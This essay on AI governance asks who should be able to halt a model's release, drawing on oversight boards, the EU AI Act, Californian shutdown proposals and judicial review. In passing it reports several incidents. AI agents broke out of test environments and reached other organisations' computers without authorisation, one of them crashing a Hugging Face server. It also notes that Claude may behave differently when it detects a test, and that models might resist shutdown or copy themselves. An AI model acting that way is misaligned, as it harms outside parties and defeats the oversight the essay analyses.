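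*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's count, Meta had adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the board. The figure counts minor clarifications and major reforms equally, so it can't show how much Meta's conduct changed. The binding decisions average roughly three a month. In 2021, users sent more than a million appeals and the board decided 20 cases.

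### What its members want AI companies to copy

Yoshino and Lemos recommend a body that makes specific decisions and publishes its reasons. They say the company should fund it irrevocably and respond publicly to both its binding decisions and its advice. They want its members to come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and lose their seats only for good cause. Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but complain that it works in near-total secrecy, since its governing agreement is not public and outsiders barely understand the shareholders' power to override the trust.

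They also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, and suggest human rights law. Another member, Suzanne Nossel, argues in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's 80-page document on Claude's behaviour is about "vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos summarise her view as being that the document recognises no rights for Claude's users and that nobody can enforce it.

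Human rights law would help with some disputes about AI, such as whether a company may hand users' conversations to the police, but it would help much less with Tern. Everyone at Northmere agrees that patients have a right to life, but the law doesn't specify how much extra risk of a cyberattack a hospital should bear in return for earlier repairs to its software.

Critics of Meta's Oversight Board have long said that the company gave it power over the wrong things. In 2020 a group of campaigners and academics calling itself the Real Facebook Oversight Board objected that the official board had too little say over how the platform spread harmful material. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

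The difference may be due to how much obedience costs. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, so it can easily promise to obey. An AI company might lose hundreds of millions of dollars if a board held back a leading model for six weeks. Meta's compliance with 200 small rulings is therefore weak evidence that a company would comply with such an expensive one.

In other respects, releases would suit such a board better than posts do. A developer launches a few major models a year, so the board could examine all of them instead of a tiny sample. But it would have to rule faster, and before the launch. A wrongly removed post that is restored after 90 days has lost much of its value, but the delay does little other harm. If the board took 90 days to review Tern, it would rule 80 days after the launch.

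The Just Security essay questions whether any single body would be enough and calls for several layers of scrutiny, including oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. It cites OpenAI's addition of mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, which the company's Safety and Security Committee did not prevent. The criticism of the result is fair, but the committee's decisions are secret, so outsiders cannot know whether it considered and approved the features or never reviewed them.

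### How company policies score on oversight

Most AI developers have nothing as elaborate as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent.

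Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was among the weakest areas of the twelve company policies they scored. Eight policies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 per cent each. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. It was also often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

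The median score for risk governance as a whole was 20 per cent, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75. This was the largest gap in the study. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of AI, but the companies could close much of this gap now with steps that other industries have taken for decades, such as appointing a risk officer or an auditor.

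The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether commitments were present but did not judge their quality. The study predates the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

Written commitments are becoming legally enforceable, which may lead companies to promise less. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. The coalition Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in 2026 to comply with such laws. OpenAI risks a fine if it violates that framework, but the coalition notes that the older Preparedness Framework contains stronger promises, including one to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of ability. The coalition also found that the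 Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. CBS News reports that Altman endorsed the idea of external evaluation, and the news agency ANI reports that he promised OpenAI would match the commitment. By November Anthropic had given six external researchers the same access as an employee to its internal systems and safety practices, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026).

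Evaluators who work inside a company get much more access than outside testers usually do. Anthropic's prospectus warns that Claude may behave differently when it detects a test, so an evaluator who sees how the company trains and monitors the model may notice things that a tester with only the finished product would miss. Evaluators inside the company can also hear from employees who disagree with management. At OpenAI, evaluators with this access might have learned in June that staff had linked suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue.

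An ordinary Anthropic employee cannot stop a release, so evaluators with an employee's access can't either. They can warn management, but how much else they can do depends on whether they may also go to the board, the trust or the public without the company's permission. Anthropic's external reviewers are in a similar position, since they may publish their disagreement with a Risk Report but cannot delay a launch.

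Few people are also available to do such work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to spend $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for independent assessments. Outside evaluation carries its own risks. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests run by an external partner, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Savage Minds' *Anthropic’s IPO* calls the accord voluntary and nonbinding, and objects that no US public authority has the power to halt a dangerous deployment.

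An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures. Northmere might pass such an audit easily. Its testers reported the way around the filter, its evaluators recorded their dissent, and the chief executive considered both before approving the launch. The auditor would have no reason to ask whether the launch was wise. Nobody can enforce the accord, so auditors will probably see only the underlying evidence that each company agrees to show them.

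The Korea Times suggests a stronger model, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals. It requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many companies must have an independent auditor verify the result. A similar rule for AI safety would require audits and let investors see when a company failed one. The auditor still could not block a model's release, but a company might delay a launch to avoid a bad report.

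## Outside bodies with stopping power under law

A legal power to stop an AI release would bind a company even if it rewrote its own safety policy, but legislators have been slow to grant one. The European Union gave that power to its regulator. Several US states have provided for outside reviewers who can test systems and report on them but cannot block a release. In November 2026 Californian officials proposed going further. Researchers have also designed bodies whose refusal would bind everyone else.

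### How the European Union can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, restrict the sale of a general-purpose AI model or have its developer withdraw or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models began on 2 August 2026.

A scientific panel can start the process. The Commission selects the panel's members, who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete EU-wide risk. The alert must include the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to, and it can also investigate without an alert.

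To gather evidence, the AI Office can then demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. It may ask for the source code or for access to the model through the interface that developers use. Such an evaluation would give it the independent test that both courts in the Anthropic cases lacked.

Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Oddly, the clause on the more severe measures of restriction, withdrawal and recall omits this test, so the Act requires only that they be necessary and appropriate. EU courts would still expect them to be proportionate.

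The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million, but might still prefer that to losing the European market. It can also settle the matter by offering safeguards, which the Commission may make binding, or challenge the Commission in the EU courts.

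The Act sets no deadline for these steps. If the panel heard about Tern on the day Northmere approved it, the known way around the filter might justify an immediate alert. But ten days would hardly be enough to obtain access, run a larger trial and reach a decision, so Tern would probably be on sale before the Commission knew whether its concern was well founded.

As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used these powers to restrict or withdraw any general-purpose model. The powers were less than four months old at that point, and the Act encourages private talks with the developer before any formal request, so the lack of public orders is a poor measure of how much pressure the Commission has applied.

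In this system, only the regulator, the Commission, can stop a release. If the independent panel sent an alert about Tern and the Commission decided to do nothing, the panel could not overrule it. American medicine has a similar arrangement, in which outside experts advise and the FDA decides. Legislators could strengthen the panel without giving it a veto by requiring the Commission to answer every alert publicly within a fixed time.

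### State laws that provide for review without a veto

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York came closest to banning dangerous deployments. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, and the final version, which takes effect in January 2027, omits the ban. Even the original bill did not appoint anyone to decide before a launch whether the ban applied. Each developer would have judged its own risk, and the state's attorney general could have sued if she disagreed.

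In September 2026 California had two new laws on outside review. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess how safe a system is. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called these verifiers "effectively super-auditors", because they can judge whether a developer has done more than the legal minimum. In the Tern case, nobody claims that Northmere has broken the law, so an auditor would have nothing to report, but a verifier could conclude that Tern needs the better filter.

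Neither law lets the reviewer stop the launch, nor does Illinois's SB 315, which also provides for outside review. The reviewer's influence depends on who reads the findings. A hospital might refuse to buy Tern without a favourable report, an insurer might charge more, and a patient suing for negligence could use a warning that Northmere had ignored. These pressures work best on a company whose customers bear the risk, and work badly where attackers use a product against people who never bought it.

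### What Californian officials proposed in November 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to build in a "kill switch". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he changed his mind after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations. In September he told two state agencies to recommend new laws within two months.

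The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report by the state's Government Operations Agency. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, whom Anthropic had consulted about its trust. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the governor presented the report in Washington on 18 November as a template for federal law. He is widely expected to run for president.

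The first recommendation is that the state set minimum safety standards for AI developers. Companies would then have to submit to independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, have enough access to the models to run the tests, and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

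This division of labour suits the two kinds of disagreement about Tern. Verifiers would measure how much the model helps attackers, and public officials would decide how much help is too much. The officials' decision would carry the legislature's authority only if legislators set the main limits themselves instead of leaving them to an agency.

The advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal version of California's existing frontier AI law would need an agency able to adjust which models and developers it covers, because Congress can take years to amend a statute. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct its mistakes sooner, so it could write tighter limits than Congress safely could, and revise them.

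### Who chooses and pays the verifiers

A verifier that depends on developers for work has a reason to please them. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him and describes two remedies in the November recommendations. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical competence. It should also consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting them choose their own.

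The second remedy could make a large difference. Suppose that three verifiers, working independently, each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a dangerous flaw in a system. If the state assigns one at random, the system is approved half the time. If the company can approach all three and use any approval it gets, the system is approved 87.5 per cent of the time. Real companies could not shop around so freely, because a thorough evaluation is slow and expensive, but they could learn which verifiers tend to be lenient.

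The officials left the final choice to the legislature. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that it was still undecided who pays and who selects, and took this as an encouraging sign. His comment appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions that doesn't show what opponents think. Tech trade associations had opposed SB 813.

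CalMatters also reports a proposal to add a surcharge to companies' audit fees and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service. The service could help researchers outside AI companies, but the surcharge would add more to the cost of a thorough review than a quick one. A levy based on a developer's size would raise money without that effect.

### Shutting down first and going to court afterwards

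The most forceful recommendation would let state officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control over the system. UA.News reports that the order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its guidance.

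Those conditions would supply much of what the order against Claude Fable 5 lacked. Officials would have to meet a stated standard, the company could appeal to a judge, and somebody would have to examine the episode afterwards. But the proposed standard is imprecise, so people could disagree in good faith about whether evidence is compelling or a danger is imminent, and judges would have to decide how far to trust the officials.

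Anthropic's draft federal bill reverses the order, requiring the Commerce Department to convince a judge before anyone stops the model. Waiting for a judge protects a company from a mistaken shutdown but leaves the public exposed in the meantime. California's proposal puts the burden of the wait on the company. That is better if the worst harm could occur within hours, provided the court moves quickly. Legislators could require a hearing within, say, three days, and let the shutdown order lapse if the state failed to defend it by then.

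The shutdown power would rarely apply to a case like Tern. A four-to-two split among six evaluators over a small trial is not compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. CalMatters describes the power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. For lesser dangers, the state would rely on its standards and the verifiers' findings.

Officials can use an emergency power only if they learn about the emergency. The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity a week before its agents crashed a server. A 48-hour deadline from that discovery would have expired five days before the crash, and a 15-day deadline eight days after it. But the shorter deadline would help only if the law counts suspicious activity as an incident before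 it has hurt anyone. Newsom had asked for the reporting rules to cover loss-of-control incidents of this kind.

A shutdown also has to work technically. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, developers would have to agree procedures with their cloud providers for stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist being switched off or copy parts of itself to other servers. This may be the most useful recommendation, because it would help a company that wanted to stop its own model as much as a state that ordered the company to do so.

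The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. Newsom had raised the idea of a special session in September, and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, urged him to call one. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, verification and "real shutdown authority".

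A more demanding version has also come from outside the state government. The California Legislative Analyst's Office has summarised a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to certify AI companies each year. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding what their systems can do, and in limited circumstances it could delay the expansion, which would give it a suspensive veto even without an emergency. The commission would also issue emergency orders, so the same people would handle routine reviews and crises. They would already know the companies well when a crisis came, but they might be reluctant to admit that they had certified something dangerous.

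### An agency, an industry body or independent auditors

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal agency with the power to block AI releases. A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the legal scholar Gadinis (2026) rejects the agency and wants independent standards, with auditors to check that companies follow them.

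Gadinis objects mainly that a federal agency would not be independent. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held, as Gadinis describes it, that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss the head of an AI agency for blocking a friend's product, or for failing to block a critic's. Gadinis makes the same objection to rival plans: Senator John Thune's proposal for an office that could block a model, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a new cabinet department, and a Treasury proposal for an industry regulator that would report to a Treasury official.

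A president's control over an agency is a serious problem if the agency makes the final decision alone. It is less serious if the agency has to persuade a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a president who controlled the Commerce Department could stop it from bringing a case but could not shut down a model without a court's agreement. Requiring that agreement therefore protects companies from a vindictive president better than it protects the public from a negligent one.

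Gadinis takes his alternative from accounting. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, which for a quarter of a century was what he calls "a club". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over, whose members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

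The example shows that a private body can become independent of the industry that created it, though in this case that depended heavily on the state. The club reformed because a public regulator refused to accept its work, and American companies take accounting standards seriously because the SEC requires listed companies to file audited accounts. If Gadinis is right about *Slaughter*, the SEC now answers to the president too, so under his scheme the White House would have no role in writing the standards but could still influence their enforcement.

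An audit would not stop a release by itself either. Northmere might publish a critical audit and launch Tern anyway. Gadinis points out that companies have sometimes restrained themselves. Microsoft's internal reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But if a company fails an audit and does not restrain itself, somebody has to decide what happens next, and only the law can require the company to wait.

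Accounting standards also drew on centuries of bookkeeping. There is not yet an agreed measure of how much a model helps an attacker, so an early AI standard might mostly check whether a company followed its own procedure. Northmere would pass that check, as it would pass an audit of its internal controls.

Hassabis favours industry funding. Companies that contribute voluntarily can threaten to leave a body that blocks their products, but they have much less leverage if the law makes them pay. The FDA gets nearly half its money from fees that companies owe whether or not it approves their drugs. When Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it would review applications. The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster.

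The same bargain could ease AI companies' fear of long delays, and would help a reviewer pay salaries closer to what those companies offer. Good testing still takes time. Gadinis mentions that METR had a month in the spring of 2026 to work with unreleased models at four companies. A reviewer that first saw Tern ten days before its launch would have to rely heavily on Northmere's own results. A deadline of 30 days from when the reviewer gets full access would be more realistic, but Northmere would have to plan for it.

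### Two designs from researchers

Most of these proposals leave the final decision with a government official or a judge. Two research papers propose giving it to a specialised board or committee.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government took over the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, without taking a position on whether it should. She proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need for its most important decisions. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, address the military use of AI research. They want universities, funders and other institutions to set up committees that could veto the transfer or deployment of a system, with legal protection for the people who use the veto.

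| Question | Technical board | Institutional veto |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Plans to train a new model or give a system wider permissions | A credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law |
| What evidence does the body see? | Staff reports at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a listed ability appears | Risk reviews, and what affected communities know about how such systems are used |
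| What standard does it apply? | The project must show that the next stage is safe | Thresholds that the institution fixes in advance |
| What does its decision do? | It permits or refuses the next step | It stops a transfer or deployment but leaves the research alone |
| Who can reverse it? | Congress, by changing the law | An appeals body |

The project would need the board's permission, so it could not proceed while the board was undecided. Such a delay would be a serious drawback for a project whose purpose would probably be to stay ahead of other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts the aim of staying ahead of authoritarian states but argues that the project's leaders must be able to give up the race if they find they cannot run it safely. At that point, the leaders could easily ignore a board that could only advise them.

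She also proposes ways to keep the board well informed. Technical staff would report abilities well before they became intolerable, and dissenters could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. For emergencies, she suggests copying a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such speed requires few resources and would be equally useful to a board outside government.

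The board's weak point is its independence. The government would be both developer and regulator, and much of the work would be secret, so journalists, customers and courts could do little to support the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote nine months before *Slaughter*. On Gadinis's reading of that case, a president who disliked a decision by the board might replace its members, even if Congress had made its decisions binding.

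Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics reviews fail when nobody has the authority to act on them. They illustrate this with a small mathematical model. If *n* people share responsibility for a decision, and each link between them works with probability *α*, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six people and *α* at 0.95, that is about 13 per cent. A second part of the model describes institutions that gain funding by being less scrupulous than their competitors. With the paper's default values, each institution does best by adopting 15 per cent of the maximum restraint.

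In the model by Sahoo and colleagues, a veto raises enforceable responsibility to 100 per cent and restraint to whatever level the veto requires, but only because they define a veto that way. The model explains why voluntary restraint may be weak, but it provides no evidence that a real committee would use its veto wisely or that anyone would obey it.

Better evidence comes from the review boards that oversee medical research on people. Under US federal rules, a university may block a study that its review board has approved, but it cannot allow one that the board has rejected. Each board must have at least one member who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. American universities have worked under such vetoes for decades. The boards sit inside the institutions they review, yet those institutions cannot overrule their vetoes, so legislators could plausibly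 require AI companies to have similar boards. But refusing a leading AI model would cost much more than refusing a study on volunteers, so a review board at an AI company would face far greater pressure.

Sahoo and colleagues want people likely to be harmed by a system to have as much power on these committees as technical experts. This partly answers the hospital patient who asks why she had no say. But the members would still need to be chosen fairly, since a campaigner who claims to speak for patients may not have consulted them. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile groups could capture a committee. Fixed triggers and a right of appeal would limit the damage a captured committee could do.

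Their veto would not apply to Tern, because Northmere is not supplying it to an army or a police force. It would have applied to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, but the law protecting the veto would have had to bind the government itself. A committee also needs a stronger justification to block an elected government's lawful plans than to block a company's launch. The case for a veto is clearest when the law already forbids the use.

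### Foreign developers and models that anyone can download

A national reviewer has the most power over companies with offices, staff and customers in its territory. California is unusually well placed because several leading developers have their headquarters there. The EU relies on its market, and its AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the developer is based.

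Downloadable models are harder to control. The Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not those that pose systemic risks. The Commission can therefore order developers to withdraw these riskier models, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already made. Al Bayan reports that California's officials acknowledged the same difficulty with models already running on independent servers. Because a veto over an open model has little value after release, a reviewer might reasonably insist on seeing such a model earlier than one like Tern, which Northmere can switch off.

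The EU's law is weaker before a model is launched. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Systems can cause harm at that stage, as when agents still being tested broke into Hugging Face. California's proposed standards would also cover training and development, and the state could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

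Opponents argue that all these powers would help China. Jefferson Public Radio reports that President Trump wants faster AI development because of competition with China. The objection is strongest against a cap on AI-led research, because a developer that stops improving its models may lose its lead. It is weaker against a short delay to a public release, because the company can keep using the model and working on the next one in the meantime. Northmere would lose six weeks of sales, and some customers might go to a foreign rival, but it would keep the expertise it used to build Tern.

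Foreign models can also make a delay less useful. If a developer abroad released a free model as capable as Tern in the fourth week, holding Tern back would protect hospitals for at most four of the six weeks, and for the last two it would only deprive them of a defensive tool. A reviewer should therefore be able to lift its veto as soon as an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere.

International inspection could narrow the gap, and Sahoo and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Its inspectors check whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promises not to build them. The inspectors cannot close a reactor, but the agency reports violations to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspecting AI developers would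 be harder, because a trained model is much easier to copy and hide than a reactor.

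## When an override is justified and how long it should last

Nuclear inspectors can expose a violation, but others decide how to respond. Similarly, some courts can declare that a law violates someone's rights, but the legislature decides whether to keep it. Waldron finds this arrangement, called weak-form review, much less objectionable than American judicial review. It suggests how an outside body could check a deployment decision without taking it over.

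### Weak-form review in Britain and Canada

Under Britain's Human Rights Act 1998, a higher court that finds a statute incompatible with a protected right may make a "declaration of incompatibility". The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) explains that the statute stays in force, and that neither the government nor Parliament has a legal duty to change it.

British courts made 63 declarations between October 2000 and July 2025, and higher courts overturned 13 of them. Of the other 50, the ministry counts 33 as dealt with and 17 as unresolved. In five of the 33 cases, Parliament had already changed the law before the court ruled. In 27, ministers or Parliament changed it afterwards. The remaining case concerned the ban on prisoners voting. MPs voted overwhelmingly in 2011 to keep the ban, and most convicted prisoners still cannot vote, but the ministry considers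 that "various measures" have dealt with the declaration.

Canadian courts can strike down laws that violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 33 of the Charter, the "notwithstanding clause", lets Parliament or a provincial legislature keep a law in force even if it conflicts with certain Charter rights. The Library of Parliament notes that legislators must invoke the clause expressly in an Act, not a regulation. The protection ends after five years unless they renew it, so voters normally get an election before any renewal. Canadian legislatures used the clause 26 times between 1982 and 2026. Quebec accounted for eight of the first ten uses. Legislatures then rarely used the clause until 2018, when several provinces began to invoke it more often.

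The clause's best-known recent use is to protect Quebec's Bill 21, a 2019 law that bans teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec invoked the clause in the law, before any court had ruled on the law. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21 on 27 November 2026. According to *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Torys, all seven judges agreed that Quebec had used the clause validly. Four held that courts may still declare that a protected law infringes rights, even though it stays in force. The court made no such declaration because one of those four wanted to strike down parts of Bill 21 on another ground and thought a declaration unnecessary.

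The judges did strike down a rule requiring members of Quebec's legislature to work with their faces uncovered, because the notwithstanding clause does not cover the right to hold elected office. Legislators can use the clause to override many rights, but not to decide who may serve in the legislature.

The five-year limit also gives opponents a date to work towards. The chair of the school board that led the case told CityNews that its campaign would continue and pointed to the next renewal in 2029 (*Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law*, 2026).

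### Whether weak review stays weak

The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum defends this kind of arrangement in *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (2013). Legislators sometimes overlook rights or avoid unpopular subjects, and courts can make them reconsider. But when courts have the final say, they may enforce rights too broadly, and politicians may leave moral questions to lawyers. Gardbaum thinks that letting courts review laws without giving them the final say keeps most of the benefit of review and avoids much of the harm. Mark Tushnet, in *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008), argues that legislators under such an arrangement can correct a mistaken ruling quickly, whereas Americans may wait decades for a constitutional amendment or new judges to correct one.

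Tushnet also doubted that the arrangement would last. Legislators might come to treat every ruling as binding, which would turn weak review into strong review, or they might ignore the courts altogether.

A law professor told CTV News that Canadian governments avoided the notwithstanding clause for many years because they feared it would hurt them politically, then used it more once the taboo was broken (*Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*). The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group that supports the clause, argues that people have overstated the political harm, since some governments won re-election after using it repeatedly. Quebec used it again in 2025 and in spring 2026 to extend its restrictions on religious symbols, according to the civil liberties group BCCLA.

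Ontario, on the other hand, used the clause in 2022 to protect a law banning a strike by school workers, then repealed the law after a public backlash. The dispute affected families across the province. Bill 21 mainly burdens a small minority, and Maddock, in *Judges should stay out of Quebec’s notwithstanding clause fight*, puts support for the kind of ban it imposes at 65 per cent of voters. Elections are therefore a better safeguard when many people are at risk. A cyberattack could harm almost anyone who needs a hospital, so voters have a personal reason to care about releases like Tern. They have less reason to protect people abroad.

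Britain's record is harder to interpret because ministers who act on a declaration may feel bound by it or may agree with it. They are also often slow to act. A 2021 declaration about the rules for legally changing gender was still under consideration four years later. Solicitors Journal's *Political responses to human rights judgments* observes that critics of the Human Rights Act worry less about declarations than about judges' duty to interpret statutes compatibly with rights where possible. Judges can use that duty to change a law's effect without sending it back to Parliament. A safety board that could decide what "serious risk" meant would have a similar power.

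Maddock also objects that a declaration about a protected law changes nothing, so Quebec had little to lose and did not argue in court that its restrictions were justified. He concludes that judges should stay out of such cases, because they decide best when both sides have something at stake. Mach (2026) reports in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that lawyers expect the ruling to encourage more challenges, so the problem may recur. A safety board that could only give advice would have the same problem, because a company could decline to answer it. The company would answer more fully if the board could delay its launch.

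### How a suspensive veto would work

A suspensive veto would let an outside body object to an AI release and delay it, while someone accountable to voters made the final decision. A British declaration does not impose such a delay. The delay matters for AI releases because Northmere cannot take back what users have learned from Tern, whereas Parliament can later repeal a bad law.

The statute should state what triggers the veto. For example, the board might be allowed to act when testers know a way to bypass a safeguard against serious harm in more than one attempt in ten. The trick against Tern's filter worked in 12 of 40 attempts. Allowing for chance, its true success rate is probably between 18 and 45 per cent, so anyone with the file could confirm that the trigger had been met. This holds even though 20 volunteers are too few to measure how much Tern helps attackers. The board would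 still have to decide whether the weakness justified a delay. This trigger might tempt companies to look less hard for weaknesses, so outsiders should run some of the tests.

When the board acts, it should publish its reasons, the evidence it relied on and what would change its mind, leaving out details that would help attackers. Northmere could then prepare an answer, and everyone else could judge whether the answer was good.

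The length of the veto should depend on what people can do in that time. Thirty days might be enough for a larger trial of Tern, but not for building the better filter, which takes six weeks. The period should begin only when the company has given the board the evidence and access it needs, because otherwise the company could wait for the veto to expire. The board should also need new evidence to block the same release again, since repeated 30-day vetoes would amount to a final one.

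The measure should be the least restrictive one that deals with the danger. *The Law of Stop* (2026) records who may order a halt under each of forty AI laws and other instruments, and what the halt applies to. Some, such as Utah's AI Policy Act, have no halting provision. A statute that creates a veto should specify what the veto applies to. The board could delay Tern's public launch but let vetted hospitals and software firms use it to repair their systems.

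Finally, the veto should expire unless an accountable body renews it, meaning one that voters can remove directly or through the politicians they elect. California's proposed shutdown orders would last until the danger had passed, but this veto would end on a known date. For Tern, the minister responsible for the regulator could decide whether to renew it, because the regulator would otherwise be judging an objection to its own decision. The minister should publish reasons for either choice and be able to renew the veto only once, for another 30 days. After that, the regulator would have to use its own powers or let the launch go ahead.

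The minister should not be able to lift a veto before the board has published its reasons. Quebec invoked the notwithstanding clause in Bill 21 before any court had ruled on the law, so its legislators never had to consider a court's objections before deciding to override them.

### Five conditions for an override

A body independent of the company and the regulator has a good case for stopping a release when five conditions hold:

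1. The people at risk had no fair say in the decision, or the decision-maker broke its own rules.
2. The possible harm is grave and hard to undo.
3. Others can check that the trigger has occurred.
4. The reviewer is independent of both the company and the regulator.
5. Somebody can reverse the reviewer.

The requirement about a fair say comes from Waldron's argument against overruling elected legislators, which does not apply to a company's private choice. Rule-breaking matters because a company that promised not to exceed a limit has little ground to complain when somebody enforces it.

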